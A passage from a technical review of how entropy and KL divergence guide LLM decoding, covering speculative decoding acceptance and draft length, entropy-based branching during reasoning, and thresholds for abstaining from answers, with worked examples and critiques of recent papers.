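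But truncated entropy doesn't always rise with the true entropy. In the earlier example, where one token has probability 0.5 and the rest is spread over 100,000 tokens, the rescaled top 20 have almost no entropy, so the distribution looks more certain than an even choice between two tokens. A program can catch this by also checking how much probability lies outside the top 20.

### Why truncation is worse for KL

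KL(p‖u) has the same error as entropy, in the opposite direction. Self-certainty is affected much more, because it gives nearly all its weight to tokens outside the top 20. The 20-token versions used in later studies are therefore different measures from self-certainty itself.

Hidden tokens can add an unlimited amount to the KL between two models' predictions, as the comparison with total variation showed. If p gives a hidden token a probability of 0.01 and q gives it 10⁻¹³, that token alone adds 0.25 nats to KL but only 0.05 nats to the entropy of p.

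The two lists of 20 tokens may also differ. If a token appears only in the first list, p is known but q is not. Setting q to zero makes the divergence infinite, and setting it to an arbitrary small number makes the result depend on that number. Treating all tokens missing from one or both lists as a single token avoids both problems and gives a lower bound on the true divergence.

### Two distributions that already exist

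Some systems already run two models, so comparing them takes almost no extra compute. For example, to speed up generation, speculative decoding uses a small draft model to propose several tokens, which a large target model then checks in one parallel pass. In the standard version, the output follows exactly the same distribution as if the target model had generated every token itself.

Suppose the target model's distribution p over three tokens is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the draft model's distribution q is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The procedure has three steps.

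1. The draft model samples a token from q.
2. The system keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. Here it always keeps the first and second tokens, and keeps the third one time in three.
3. After a rejection, it samples a replacement in proportion to max(0, p − q). Only the first token has a positive difference here, so it is always the replacement.

The system outputs the first token with probability 0.4 as an accepted draft and 0.2 as a replacement, for a total of 0.6, matching the target probability. It outputs the third with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. When the draft contains several tokens, the system checks them in order and discards everything after the first rejection. If it accepts them all, it gets one more token from the same pass of the target model.

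Speculative decoding trades extra arithmetic for less delay. If each draft token has an independent chance a of acceptance and the draft model proposes n tokens, each target pass yields on average

(1 − a^(n+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and n = 5 this is 3.69. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that the target then performs 1.63 times as many operations as in ordinary generation, because it also checks tokens that the system discards. If running the draft model once takes 5 per cent as long as a target pass, the speed-up falls from 3.69 to 2.95. In their experiments with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, generation was two to three times faster.

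The system can compute the KL divergence between draft and target with under a million operations per token if it keeps the draft's full distributions. It gets one value for each accepted token and one for the first rejected token. Later positions are useless because they follow a discarded token, and the extra token after a fully accepted draft has no draft distribution. Some drafters produce no distributions. *AgSpec* (2026), a method for coding agents, copies likely continuations from existing text, so it has no draft entropy and relies instead on match length and past acceptance. Even when the divergence is available, a large value may mean only that the small model lacks knowledge.

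### Acceptance and total variation

The probability of accepting a draft token is the overlap between the two distributions:

P(accept) = Σᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) = 1 − TV(p, q)

In the three-token example, the probability of accepting a draft token is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is 1 minus the total variation distance of 0.2. Leviathan and colleagues proved this relation in the original speculative decoding paper. *TETRIS* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) wrongly describes their result as 1 minus the KL divergence, possibly because Leviathan and colleagues write their distance as D_LK, which looks like the usual D_KL but equals total variation.

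Subtracting the KL divergence from 1 doesn't give the acceptance rate. In the example, 1 − KL(p‖q) is 0.87 and 1 − KL(q‖p) is 0.83, but the true acceptance rate is 0.8. If the draft gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 while the target gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the acceptance rate is 0.02 but 1 − KL is −3.5, which can't be a probability.

By Pinsker's inequality, KL guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 1 − √(KL/2), which is 90 per cent at a divergence of 0.02 nats. *Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2025) shows that KL also limits the speed-up when the draft model proposes many alternatives. Under simplifying assumptions, the average number of tokens per target pass can't exceed (log|V| + log(k + 1)) / KL, where |V| is the vocabulary size and k is the number of drafted tokens. With a divergence of 0.5 nats and 64 drafted tokens, the limit is about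 32 tokens, well above the speed-ups that practical systems achieve.

Greedy decoding follows a different rule. The system accepts a draft token only if it is also the target's most likely token. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, derives the smallest KL(p‖q) at which the top tokens can differ. If the target's two highest probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the threshold is

p₁ log(2p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ log(2p₂ / (p₁ + p₂))

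The threshold is 0.051 nats for the 0.6/0.3/0.1 target and 0.37 for a 0.9/0.1 target, and it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. A divergence below the threshold guarantees acceptance, but a draft above it can still be accepted. The draft in the example has a divergence of 0.13, more than twice the threshold, but it ranks the same token first as the target.

Top-token agreement can also understate how similar two models are. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other reverses them, greedy decoding always rejects the draft's token, while sampling accepts it 98 per cent of the time. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) measured agreement with the target's top token and the probability of acceptance on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 1.5-billion-parameter draft. Raising the temperature from 0.3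 to 0.9 reduced agreement from 0.917 to 0.836, but the acceptance probability fell only from 0.927 to 0.915.

Rejections in Meng's experiments clustered at words such as "wait", "however" and "check", where the reasoning may change direction. Under sampling, the acceptance rate was 0.788 at these words and at least 0.93 at numbers and operators. Rejections did not become more common later in the response once Meng excluded responses that reached the length limit.

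Some systems give up exact sampling to accept more draft tokens, and they can base the acceptance rule directly on KL or JS divergence. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) describes several. One accepts any draft token when the JS divergence between the draft and target distributions is below a limit. Two others accept more draft tokens by replacing the target distribution p with an altered version π. One limits KL(p‖π) and the other limits KL(π‖p). Limiting KL(π‖p) rules out any token that the target's own sampling settings exclude, because allowing it would make the divergence infinite.

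KL also remains common for training draft models, even though total variation determines acceptance. If the target gives 0.5 to a set of tokens and the draft gives them only 0.0001, small changes in the draft's logits hardly change the total variation loss, so training progresses little, whereas KL gives a strong correction. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) therefore starts training with a loss close to KL and gradually moves to total variation. In fine-tuning, this raised the average accepted length by 9.8 per cent over ordinary log-loss training.

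### Using entropy and KL to set the draft length

The best draft length depends on where the target will first reject a token, because any later draft tokens are discarded and stopping sooner can require extra target passes. Leviathan and colleagues estimated that knowing exactly where each draft would fail could improve the speed-up by up to about 60 per cent over a fixed length. The system has to choose the length before the target runs, so it can use the draft's entropy but not the current KL divergence.

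Agrawal, Jeon and Lee (2024), in *AdaEDL*, stop drafting when

1 − √(0.2 H) < λ

where H is the draft's entropy and λ is a threshold that adapts to recent acceptance. The left side is meant as an approximate minimum for the acceptance probability. It matches Pinsker's inequality if the KL divergence is 0.4 times the draft's entropy, but nothing forces the two to be related in this way. If draft and target both split their probability evenly between "big" and "large", the formula gives 0.63 although acceptance is certain. If the draft gives 0.99 to one year and the target gives 0.99 to another, it gives 0.89 although acceptance is 0.02.

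The rule still worked well in its first tests. With Llama2-7B as the target and a 115-million-parameter draft model, Agrawal and colleagues reached 56.9 tokens per second on summarization, 57.1 on creative writing and 45.2 on translation. This was 4 to 11 per cent faster than the best of the three fixed draft lengths they tried, which reached 54.1, 54.7 and 40.9. Stopping on the draft model's top probability instead of entropy was almost as fast on creative writing (56.6) and translation (45.1).

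Newer drafters leave less room for stopping rules to improve speed. *DLoop* (Gu, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these rules to two drafters for Qwen3-4B. EAGLE-3 drafts one token at a time, and DSpark produces seven in a single pass. To decide when to stop, AdaEDL and SVIP use entropy, BiLD uses the top probability, and DDD uses the combined probability of its candidate drafts. The table gives the average speed-up over ordinary generation on eight benchmarks.

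| Rule | EAGLE-3 | DSpark |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter's standard settings | 3.35 | 3.77 |
| AdaEDL | 3.33 | 3.73 |
| SVIP | 3.36 | 3.65 |
| BiLD | 3.39 | 3.74 |
| DDD | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| DLoop | 3.77 | 4.76 |

The entropy rules made almost no difference to EAGLE-3 and slowed DSpark down. Stopping DSpark early saves no drafting time, because all seven tokens come from the same pass. DLoop drafts another block before the target model checks anything, as long as the total surprisal of the latest block is low, usually at most 0.5 nats. Much of its gain depends on extra training of the drafter for this. Without that training, the speed-ups were 3.52 and 3.79.

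*LibraSpec* (2026) criticizes entropy and confidence rules for ignoring how long verification takes. Even a perfect estimate of acceptance would not be enough to choose the draft length, which also depends on how much time each extra token adds to the target model's check.

KL can still help with the next draft, after the target has checked the last one. Yang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *DSDE*, found a correlation of only −0.339 between draft entropy and acceptance on a summarization task, so entropy accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation. Their method uses the average KL of the last step and the ratio of its recent variance to its longer-term variance. It computes a penalty

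(e^(2 × average KL) − 1) × variance ratio

and shortens the next draft in proportion. With an average KL of 0.1 nats, a ratio of 1.5 and a permitted range of 2 to 10 tokens, the penalty is 0.33 and the next draft has about seven tokens. With an average KL of 0.4, the penalty exceeds 1 and the draft falls to the minimum of two.

Yang and colleagues report latency competitive with leading methods, and steadier results when the acceptance rate is low. Obtaining the KL values took little extra computation, but using them to change the draft length at every step prevented the use of CUDA Graphs, which speed up GPUs by replaying a recorded sequence of operations. Requests with short drafts also had to wait for those with longer drafts in the same batch, so the researchers added a shared upper limit on draft length.

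*TETRIS* chooses which requests in a batch should get longer drafts. It ranks draft tokens by the probability that the draft model gives to the whole draft up to that point, and sends the highest-ranked ones to the target model. Wu and colleagues found that this choice took less than 0.3 milliseconds, while drafting a token took over 2.5 milliseconds. *TETRIS* raised throughput by up to 5.25 per cent over the best alternative they tested.

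Entropy may be more useful for setting the draft budget for a whole type of task than for stopping the draft at individual tokens. In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) split ten benchmarks into low- and high-entropy halves by the average entropy of the target's predictions. With the parallel drafter DFlash and greedy decoding on Qwen3-4B, doubling the verification budget from 8 to 16 tokens raised throughput by 20 per cent on the low-entropy half and 5 per cent on the high-entropy half.

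## When to branch

The usual argument for branching at high-entropy tokens has three premises and a conclusion.

1. High entropy marks a point with several live continuations, any of which the model could plausibly write.
2. These continuations lead to different outcomes.
3. The system can recognize the better outcome afterwards.
4. Extra computation therefore belongs at high-entropy tokens and is mostly wasted elsewhere.

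### Forking tokens

There is good evidence that high entropy often marks points where reasoning could continue in different ways. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) analyzes over a million tokens of reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote for problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. The paper calls this high-entropy fifth "forking tokens". The common tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often introduce a new piece of reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The 0.672-nat threshold is not very demanding, since a 60/40 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.673 nats.

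They then changed the temperature separately for tokens above and below the threshold. Lowering it hurt accuracy much more at the forking tokens than at the others. Raising it also worked far better at the forking tokens; at the others, it could make the model write nonsense. We would expect these results if forking tokens have several acceptable alternatives and most other tokens have only one. But extra randomness at the forking tokens would be just as harmless if all the alternatives led to the same answer.

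Wang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points on AIME 2025 compared with training on all tokens, but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results. Forking tokens as a group therefore matter for learning, but the experiment didn't measure how many of them individually change an answer.

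### From different words to different outcomes

We can split a token's entropy into a part that affects the outcome and a part that does not. Let oₓ be the distribution of final outcomes if the model writes token x next and then continues as usual. Let ō be the average of these distributions, weighted by the token probabilities. Then

H = Σₓ p(x) KL(oₓ‖ō) + H(token | outcome)

The KL term measures how much we learn about the outcome from the next token. The last term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once we know the outcome. Each of the three examples below is a choice between two equally likely tokens, where the outcome is a right or wrong answer.

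| Choice | Chance of a right answer after each token | Entropy (nats) | Part that affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "big" or "large" | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two methods of solution | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| "1912" or "1913" | 1 and 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A token's entropy is the sum of a part that affects the outcome and a part that doesn't. Neither part can be negative, so the part that affects the outcome never exceeds the entropy. Resampling a token will therefore rarely change anything when its entropy is close to zero, but when entropy is high, the choice of token may or may not matter.

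Studies of real reasoning also show that entropy is better at finding most of the forks than at avoiding false alarms. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens used to plan the next stage of a solution. Most of them were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens were used this way. The rest mostly reflected variations in phrasing or calculation. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) studied an agent that analyses audio and video, and found that 79.2 per cent of the steps identified as forks had above-average entropy for their run.

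Defining a fork by its effect on the outcome avoids the false alarms. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a fork only if replacing it leads to a very different outcome, which it estimates by resampling the rest of the text. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) uses entropy only to shortlist tokens, then swaps them and generates continuations to see whether the swap matters. This rules out harmless choices such as "company" or "company's". But generating continuations at every candidate fork uses the computation that a good branching signal is supposed to save.

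High-entropy tokens also cluster. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) compares five ways of placing forks with the same computing budget. It measures how often at least one branch was right and how much the passages after a fork differed in meaning.

| Where the program forks | At least one right answer (%) | Difference between passages |
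|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0 | 0.080 |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0 | 0.107 |
| Evenly spaced positions | 13.3 | 0.085 |
| Steps that receive the most attention | 14.7 | 0.087 |
| Start of the highest-entropy sentences | 17.3 | 0.105 |

Forking at high-entropy tokens produced the most varied passages but fewer correct answers than forking at even intervals. Yu and colleagues explain that the forks fell close together, so the program kept resampling one uncertain stretch. Averaging entropy over each sentence spread the forks out. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method for training agents that instead requires at least 64 tokens between forks.

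### Entropy-Gated Branching

Entropix, an open-source sampler from 2024, was an early attempt to use these signals during generation. Evans and colleagues describe it as switching between decoding strategies according to entropy and varentropy. At uncertain points it might insert a pause token or a prompt to reason step by step.

*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single entropy threshold to decide when to branch and a separate model to judge the results. The system keeps K partial solutions and extends each by one reasoning step at a time.

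1. The model writes the next step while the program monitors the entropy of each token. If entropy stays below the threshold, the program keeps this step as the only candidate.
2. If entropy exceeds the threshold, the program rolls back to the first token where this happened.
3. From there, the model writes W alternative continuations.
4. The program removes duplicates. A process reward model, trained to judge intermediate steps, scores the candidates from all the partial solutions, and the program keeps the best K.

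Suppose K and W are both 4 and only one of the four partial solutions reaches an uncertain token. The program then compares 4 + 3 = 7 candidates, whereas ordinary step-by-step beam search always compares 16. The paper's pseudocode is simpler than this description because it checks entropy once per step and has no rollback.

Li and colleagues compared Entropy-Gated Branching with beam search on six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of mathematics problems and two levels of mock exams for financial analysts. Entropy-Gated Branching was more accurate in 20 of the 30 comparisons, less accurate in eight and equal in two. It was more accurate in 13 of the 15 comparisons with Qwen models but only 7 of the 15 with Llama models. It was also 31 to 75 per cent faster, so it would be useful even if it only matched beam search's accuracy.

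The best threshold varied widely between models. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, with thresholds in bits. A threshold of zero means branching at every step, which amounts to beam search. "Never" means majority voting over independent responses.

| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.8 | 64.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 78.4 |
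| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.8 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 57.8 |

Li and colleagues describe broad ranges of safe thresholds, but Qwen3-8B gained nearly 11 points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1, and the smallest Llama model did best when it branched everywhere. The high thresholds that suit the Qwen models are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a fork, because an even choice between two methods has an entropy of only 1 bit and a threshold of 2 or 3 bits would exclude it.

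In a sample of 50 entropy spikes, Li and colleagues found that 39 led to a flawed step. To interpret this figure, we would need the error rate at other tokens. Even when a step is flawed, the model might not write a sound one if it tried again.

The third premise, that the better continuation can be recognized, depends on the reward model, whose quality can matter more than the branching rule. With the smallest Llama model, replacing one reward model with another raised beam search's accuracy on MATH-500 from 39.6 to 45.8 per cent. Switching from beam search to Entropy-Gated Branching lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points with the first reward model and 1.6 with the second. The default reward model has 7 billion parameters, which makes it larger than four of the six models whose outputs it scored.

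Longer reasoning can also be a better use of computation than branching. On the harder financial exam, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 per cent by default and 61.4 per cent with Entropy-Gated Branching. With its built-in thinking mode and no branching, it scored 68.8 per cent. Combining the two raised the score to 73.0 per cent, but the average time per question rose from about 60 seconds for branching alone to about 280 seconds.

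### Entropy-Tree

In *Entropy-Tree*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to filter out uncertainty about unimportant words such as "the" and "it". Their program branches only if entropy is in the top fifth and so is the largest attention weight that the most likely next token gives to any earlier token. It then starts one branch from each of the most likely tokens. It stops branching once the tree has 20 leaves and completes each one by ordinary sampling.

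The main measure was pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 responses is right. Across three Qwen2.5 models and seven question sets, the tree beat 20 independent samples in 15 of 21 comparisons, tied in four and lost in two. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@20 rose from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent (7 to 11 of 30 problems) on AIME 2025.

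Pass@20 is a realistic measure only when someone can recognize the right answer among the 20. That is possible for a program with reliable tests, but not for most questions that people ask. On GPQA, where each question has four options, 20 random guesses would include the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time, so a higher pass@20 may only mean that the answers are more varied. Majority voting is also harder to justify on the leaves than on independent samples, because a token with a probability of 0.1 gets one branch, the same as a token with a probability of 0.6. The leaves therefore don't reflect how often the model would give each answer.

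In a test on MATH-500, branching at high-entropy tokens clearly beat branching equally often at random tokens. Wei and colleagues also raised the entropy threshold from the top fifth to the top tenth, which moved the branches later and lowered accuracy. They suggest early branches are more useful. Neither test removed the attention filter, so its contribution is unknown.

### EDEN

Evans and colleagues let the number of branches grow with entropy instead of using a threshold. Their method, EDEN (entropy-informed decoding), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. At each position, the program extends a partial text with its B most likely next tokens, where

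B = max(1, ⌊B_max × H / log|V|⌋)

B_max is the maximum number of branches, and the brackets mean rounding down. The program first generates a greedy answer. It then scores each partial text by its total log-probability, adjusted for length. It keeps the B_max highest-scoring texts and drops any branch that can no longer beat the greedy answer's score.

Evans and colleagues support this rule with a theorem. They define a token's value as its log-probability plus the score of the best text that could follow it. The system has to estimate these values, and its regret is the score it loses by choosing tokens that are not the best. According to the theorem, which makes four main assumptions, if entropy varies between positions, using more of a fixed budget where entropy is high gives lower expected regret than dividing it evenly.

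- Large errors in the estimated values are very rare, and the variance of the errors falls in proportion to the computation spent.
- The score is a sum of bounded terms, one for each token.
- Two tokens that lead to similar next-token distributions also lead to texts with similar best scores.
- The gap in value between the best token and its rivals shrinks as entropy rises.

The last assumption is doubtful. Evans and colleagues derive it from a lower bound on the gap between the top two log-probabilities. That bound falls as entropy rises, but the gap itself may not. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and 100,000 others share the rest equally, entropy is 6.4 nats and the gap is 11.5. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, entropy is 0.69 nats and the gap is zero. Evans and colleagues also prove only that the ideal allocation beats an equal one. An allocation that rises too steeply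 with entropy could do worse than an equal one.

The printed formula hardly ever produces a branch if it uses the full vocabulary. With B_max = 5, as in the main experiments, a second branch requires 40 per cent of the maximum entropy. For Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this is about 4.7 nats, the entropy of an even choice among 110 tokens. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, text that averaged 5 nats per token was mostly nonsense.

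EDEN's results differ from those of greedy decoding, so it must have branched at much lower entropy in practice. An appendix gives the formula without the division by log|V|, which would add a second branch at 0.4 nats. The paper also allows computing entropy over only the most likely tokens; with ten tokens, the second branch would come at 0.92 nats. Evans and colleagues do not state which version they used for the main results.

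The results below are percentages for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HumanEval tests code writing, and SciBench contains college-level science problems. An expansion adds one token to one partial text.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 4.9 |
| Majority vote of five | 78.7 | 30.8 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Beam search, width 3 | 81.5 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 6.9 |
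| EDEN | 80.5 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 7.4 |
| EDEN's average number of expansions | 598 | 840 | 965 | 1,018 |

EDEN beat beam search on three of the four benchmarks, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap on all of them. On MATH500, for example, each method's accuracy is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Beam search's figure of 1,200 expansions on every benchmark is exactly three times the 400-token limit, so it looks like a maximum. EDEN's figures are averages, so the real reduction in expansions may be smaller. Uneven branching also makes it harder to use a GPU efficiently.

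EDEN searches for probable text, which is not always correct. If the model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.99, EDEN will not branch there, and even if it did, its scoring would still favour the wrong year. Evans and colleagues added a bonus from a process reward model, which raised accuracy from 32 to 36 per cent on 50 MATH500 problems. The gain is only two problems, but it fits the evidence from Entropy-Gated Branching that a separate judge helps.

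### Branching where the answer changes

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) directly measures how much each step changes the model's answer. Steps end at line breaks. After each one, the program inserts a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and reads the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. It then computes the JS divergence between the answer distributions before and after the step, and branches just before the step with the largest divergence.

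Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 0.8 and "15" a probability of 0.2 before a step, and the reverse after it. The JS divergence between the two distributions is 0.19 nats, even if every token in the step had low entropy. If a step only rephrases the previous one, the divergence should be close to zero, however uncertain the wording. The probability of the right answer's first token can have changed by at most √(2 JS), which is 0.1 for a JS divergence of 0.005.

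The study calls this belief-shift branching and tests two other versions that use the model's internal activations. One measures how strongly each layer already favours the final answer. The other learns a direction in the activations that corresponds to a change in confidence.

Before any training, the study compared the rules with estimates of where the chance of success changed. Each of four models answered 60 AIME problems and 198 GPQA questions once. The model then wrote 16 new completions from each of up to 128 line breaks in each response, and the share of correct completions was the estimated chance of success at that point. Each rule chose ten line breaks. The study joined the estimates at those ten points with straight lines and measured the rule's error as the distance from the curve through all the estimates.

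| Rule | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 2.874 | 4.499 |
| Learned activation direction | 3.999 | 5.935 |
| Change across layers | 4.061 | 5.938 |
| Answer probe with JS divergence | 4.071 | 5.988 |
| Ratings by GPT-5.5 | 4.069 | 6.042 |
| Line breaks chosen without regard to content | 4.089 | 6.056 |
| Entropy | 4.100 | 6.041 |
| Even spacing | 4.156 | 6.124 |
| Random | 4.168 | 6.133 |

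Entropy did slightly worse than the line-break rule on AIME and slightly better on GPQA. A belief-shift rule ranked first for every model on both benchmarks, but by small margins. The answer probe closed 7 to 9 per cent of the gap between random placement and the best possible choice, while entropy closed 5 to 6 per cent. Part of that gap is noise that no rule could predict, because the best possible choice is fitted to errors in the estimated success rates. With 16 completions, an estimated rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 12.5 points.

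Entropy can be a poor guide to where to branch, as one geometry problem shows. The model's success rate varied between 62 and 100 per cent early in the response, then stayed at 100 per cent. Six of the ten forks chosen by entropy came after that point, when only the wording was still uncertain. All ten forks chosen by the probe fell in the first 26 per cent of the response.

The probe has a weakness too, because it elicits the model's immediate answer rather than the one the model would eventually reach. A calculation with only one plausible result can change the immediate answer from a guess to a certainty, even though every branch would have reached the same result. In the geometry example, the fork with the highest JS divergence, 0.527, changed the success rate by only 6 points.

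The study then used the rules in reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote four responses, and the program branched once from each response to produce two more continuations. Comparing the results of the branches shows which steps to reinforce. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and on competitive programming. "Midpoint" means branching halfway through the response.

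| Model and task | Midpoint | "Entropy" | Answer probe | Change across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, code | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| Nemotron-9B, mathematics | 40.9 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron-9B, code | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.4 |

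Belief-shift branching gave clear gains with OLMo and with Nemotron on mathematics. For Nemotron on code, midpoint branching, which ignores the content, did best. The differences for Qwen were about a point or less, and some reversed when the researchers chose the training checkpoint differently.

The rule labelled "entropy" in this experiment used the average surprisal of the tokens in each segment, which also depends on which tokens the model sampled. Averaging can also hide a single uncertain token in a long segment. The results therefore provide little evidence about rules that branch at the individual token with the highest entropy.

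One reason for Qwen's small gains may be that training had made its answers less varied. In a test on six problems, 63 per cent of new continuations from a trained Qwen model reached the same answer as the original response, compared with 5 per cent for the base model. When most branches reach the same answer, choosing a good place to branch helps little. JS divergence still helped to find positions where the answer was more likely to change. Branches disagreed with the original answer 55 per cent of the time in the third of positions with the highest divergence, and 24 per cent in the lowest third.

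Each probe in mathematics processes about ten tokens, and the program used at most 16 probes per response. In code, each probe also generates 16 tokens. According to the study, probing takes 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of the computation in a training step for mathematics and 0.7 to 4.3 per cent for code, but most of a training step's computation goes to updating the model. Compared with generation alone, the probes added 2 to 6 per cent for mathematics and 3 to 26 per cent for code. These figures are more relevant to someone who wants to branch while answering a user.

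### When uncertain wording means an uncertain outcome

Entropy works best as a branching signal when the next token largely determines the outcome. This is clearest for short answers, such as a year or a multiple-choice letter, but it can also be true of an agent's choice of tool. *Branching Policy Optimization* measures entropy only at the first token of each agent step, where the alternatives are more likely to be different actions than different phrasings. The paper justifies using entropy partly on the grounds that one alternative, disagreement between estimates of future success, needs an extra model that is unreliable early in training.

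The start of a solution is another promising place, because the model may still be choosing a method. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, have the model write up to 2,048 tokens greedily, then sample 32 continuations from the least confident token and take a majority vote. Confidence here is based on the ten most likely tokens, much like the truncated version of self-certainty. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and, taken literally, would select the most certain token.)

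Branching at a chosen early token used 3 to 30 per cent fewer tokens than writing 32 responses from the beginning, with accuracy between 4.8 points lower and 4.0 points higher. The largest saving was for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, where full responses averaged about 21,000 tokens. Sharing up to 2,048 tokens can save at most 10 per cent, so most of that saving must have come from shorter continuations. The main comparison did not include branching at an arbitrary early token, so it is unclear how much the choice of token contributed.

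The model's wording can still be uncertain after it has settled on an answer, while it explains or checks that answer. The wording can also be uncertain when every possible answer is acceptable, as with the UK city. Neither entropy nor the answer probe is likely to expose a confident mistake. In that case, a new source of information is more useful than another branch.

For long reasoning, a sensible compromise is to rule out positions by entropy and choose among the rest with a second signal. The program could then probe the answer only around the remaining positions and keep a minimum distance between forks. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* already filters by entropy first, but it then generates full continuations instead of probing. None of these studies tested entropy filtering with probes, which takes less compute.

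## When to abstain, stop or ask

A system should decline to answer when the expected loss from a wrong answer outweighs the expected gain from a right one. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50 per cent for c = 1, 75 per cent for c = 3 and 90 per cent for c = 9. Kalai and colleagues state the same rule in reverse, with a threshold of t corresponding to a penalty of t/(1 − t). (They give the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

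Often the system can do something more useful than abstain, such as search for the answer. If the best alternative to answering immediately has an expected score of V, the threshold for answering becomes (c + V)/(1 + c). Suppose c is 3 and a search leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, with a deduction of 0.2 points for the delay. Then V is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the threshold rises to 85 per cent. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right should therefore search if it can, but answer if the only alternative is "I don't know".

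### Turning entropy into a chance of being right

An engineer can't derive the cutoff from the entropy formula alone, because entropy is not a probability of error. One common shortcut is to reject any question with an entropy above −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats. *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this fails. The question was how far B jumped if A jumped 13 inches, which was 2 inches farther than B. Three of the model's five answers were right, but the entropy was 1.40 nats, so the shortcut would have rejected the question.

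It is better to choose the cutoff using held-out questions, which were not used to build the system and whose answers someone has graded. The table below shows invented results for 500 such questions, in groups of 100. The last three columns are cumulative, so each row gives the results if the system answers that group and all the groups above it.

| Mean entropy (nats) | Right answers in group | Coverage | Errors among answered | Total score, c = 3 |
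|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 96 | 20% | 4.0% | 84 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 88 | 40% | 8.0% | 136 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 78 | 60% | 12.7% | 148 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 60 | 80% | 19.5% | 88 |
| Above 0.4 | 38 | 100% | 28.0% | −60 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. Its right-hand end is the error rate without abstention, here 28 per cent. With a useful signal, the curve falls towards the left, while a useless signal would give a flat line at 28 per cent, because abstaining at random doesn't change the error rate.

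The threshold of 75 per cent applies to each group, not to the average. Only 60 per cent of the answers in the fourth group are right, so answering that group lowers the score by 60 points, even though 80.5 per cent of all answers given at 80 per cent coverage are right.

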